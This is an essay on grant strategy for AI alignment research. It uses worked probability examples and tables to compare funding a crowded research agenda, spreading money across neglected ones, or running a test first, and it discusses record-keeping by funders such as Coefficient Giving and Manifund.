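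Finally, the funder should keep a dated record of the evidence behind each grant, including its estimates of v and q at the time, the main results it relied on and who produced them. If it relied on the same paper for eight grants, it has only one line of evidence for them. The funder could also use the record to check whether its estimates fell when bad results came in. Public databases can't replace this record because they list sums and recipients but not reasons. They can also be incomplete. Manifund notes that the $160 million grant to Resolution was missing from Coefficient Giving's own database.

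All this takes staff time, which Coefficient Giving describes as the main limit on its work. It recently approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Long questionnaires would also make no sense for the grants of up to $20,000 that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, awards on a 15-minute application. But Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on control, and a page or two of answers would be little work for funding of that size.

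### A ninth group or a first one

Suppose eight groups pursue an agenda with v = 0.5 and q = 0.15, while nobody pursues another with v = 0.15 and the same q. By the marginal-team formula, a ninth group on the crowded agenda adds 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85⁸, or 0.020, to the chance of success. The first group on the neglected agenda adds slightly more, 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.023, even though that agenda's hypothesis is less than a third as likely to be right.

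A decisive test could reverse that ranking by raising v for the crowded agenda to 0.9, in which case the ninth group would add 0.037. The ranking also reverses if the eight groups are so similar that they amount to only three independent attempts. With v still at 0.5, a ninth group with a different approach then adds 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85³, or 0.046.

| Assumptions | Ninth group on the crowded agenda | First group on the neglected agenda |
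|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| v for the crowded agenda is 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| v for the neglected agenda is 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| q is 0.05 for every group | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| q is 0.30 for every group | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| Eight groups amount to three attempts, and the ninth differs | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| The ninth group copies an existing one exactly | 0 | 0.023 |
| Success on either agenda would be enough | 0.020 | 0.014 |

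The neglected agenda's lead in the first row is much smaller than the likely error in the guesses. The lead disappears if v for the crowded agenda is 0.55 instead of 0.5, or if the eight groups amount to seven independent attempts and the ninth group's attempt is different.

The last row is a serious problem for the neglected agenda, because many alignment agendas are rival answers to the same question. If the crowded agenda has already produced a working method, a second one from the neglected agenda may add little. But developers may need several safeguards that fail in different ways, in which case a success on the neglected agenda would be worth more.

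A funder can read eight proposals and see whether they use the same method on the same models. This is a better use of its time than trying to estimate v more precisely. Nobody can distinguish a v of 0.50 from one of 0.55 in alignment research, and the difference between a copy and a new approach matters more here than any plausible correction to v.

### Spread, concentrate or test

Now suppose the funder can pay for eight more groups, and one success on any agenda would be enough. Besides the crowded agenda there are eight neglected ones, each with v = 0.15, and their hypotheses are independent. The funder could put one group on each neglected agenda, or put all eight on the crowded agenda with new approaches. It could also spend two groups' budgets on a test of the crowded agenda that is right 90% of the time. It would then put the other six groups on the crowded agenda if the result is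 good, or on six of the neglected ones if the result is bad.

| Policy | Chance of success if the existing eight are independent | Chance of success if they amount to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No new groups | 0.364 | 0.193 |
| Spread | 0.470 | 0.327 |
| Concentrate | 0.463 | 0.416 |
| Test, then place six groups | 0.499 | 0.426 |

Spreading and concentrating do almost equally well when the existing groups are independent. Testing first does best in both columns, but in the first column it does worse than spreading if the test costs as much as four groups.

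The best reason to spread money is that it limits shared risk, but it also lets a funder discover agendas that deserve more. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a $143,000 grant that started Timaeus in August 2023. Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside models during training, later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million grant. Manifund chose this example because it turned out well, and a large later grant is evidence of another funder's confidence but doesn't prove that the research works. Still, a funder can make small first grants and decide later which to expand.

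Cheap AI labour strengthens the case for spreading money across agendas. If AI agents cut the cost of a group by 90%, the same money would buy 80 groups. Putting ten on each neglected agenda would raise the chance of success to 0.77, while putting all 80 on the crowded agenda could not raise it above 0.5. The gain depends on the agents making different attempts. If the ten groups on each agenda were copies, they would count as one group, and the chance would fall back to 0.47.

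The main objection to spreading is that uncorrelated agendas are hard to find. Many could share an assumption, for example that future systems will work much like today's language models. If the eight neglected agendas all depended on one hypothesis with v = 0.15, spreading would give 0.433, less than concentrating. Small groups may also lack the people or computing power to test an idea properly.

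The strongest reason to concentrate is short timelines, the possibility that transformative AI is only a few years away. A neglected agenda may need years to recruit researchers and develop methods, while an established one can use money immediately. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Concentration also performs well when the existing groups resemble each other and the new ones do not (second column).

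The main objection to a crowded agenda is that all its projects are at risk if the favoured hypothesis is wrong, and short timelines leave less time to recover. Projects that copy existing approaches would also add nothing, and a dominant funder makes copying more likely when it rewards proposals that resemble its past successes.

A test can reduce the largest uncertainty before the funder commits most of the money. Cheap AI labour can also help by speeding up experiments and replications. But alignment has no equivalent of a phase 3 trial, so it may have no test that is right 90% of the time. A poor test could be worse than none, because it would make the funder confident in funding the wrong work.

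Waiting for the test result could also make some successes arrive too late. In the first column, testing raises the chance of success by 0.136 over what the existing eight groups would achieve alone, while spreading raises it by 0.106. Spreading would be better if the delay made more than about a fifth of the additional successes from testing arrive too late. A test that takes two months could be worth running even under short timelines, but one that takes two years probably would not be.

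A funder that cannot find a quick enough test can divide its eight new groups between the crowded agenda and neglected ones. When the existing groups are independent, the best split is three on the crowded agenda and five on neglected ones, which gives 0.479. That is only slightly better than spreading or concentrating the new groups completely, so the exact split matters less than making sure the three on the crowded agenda try something new.
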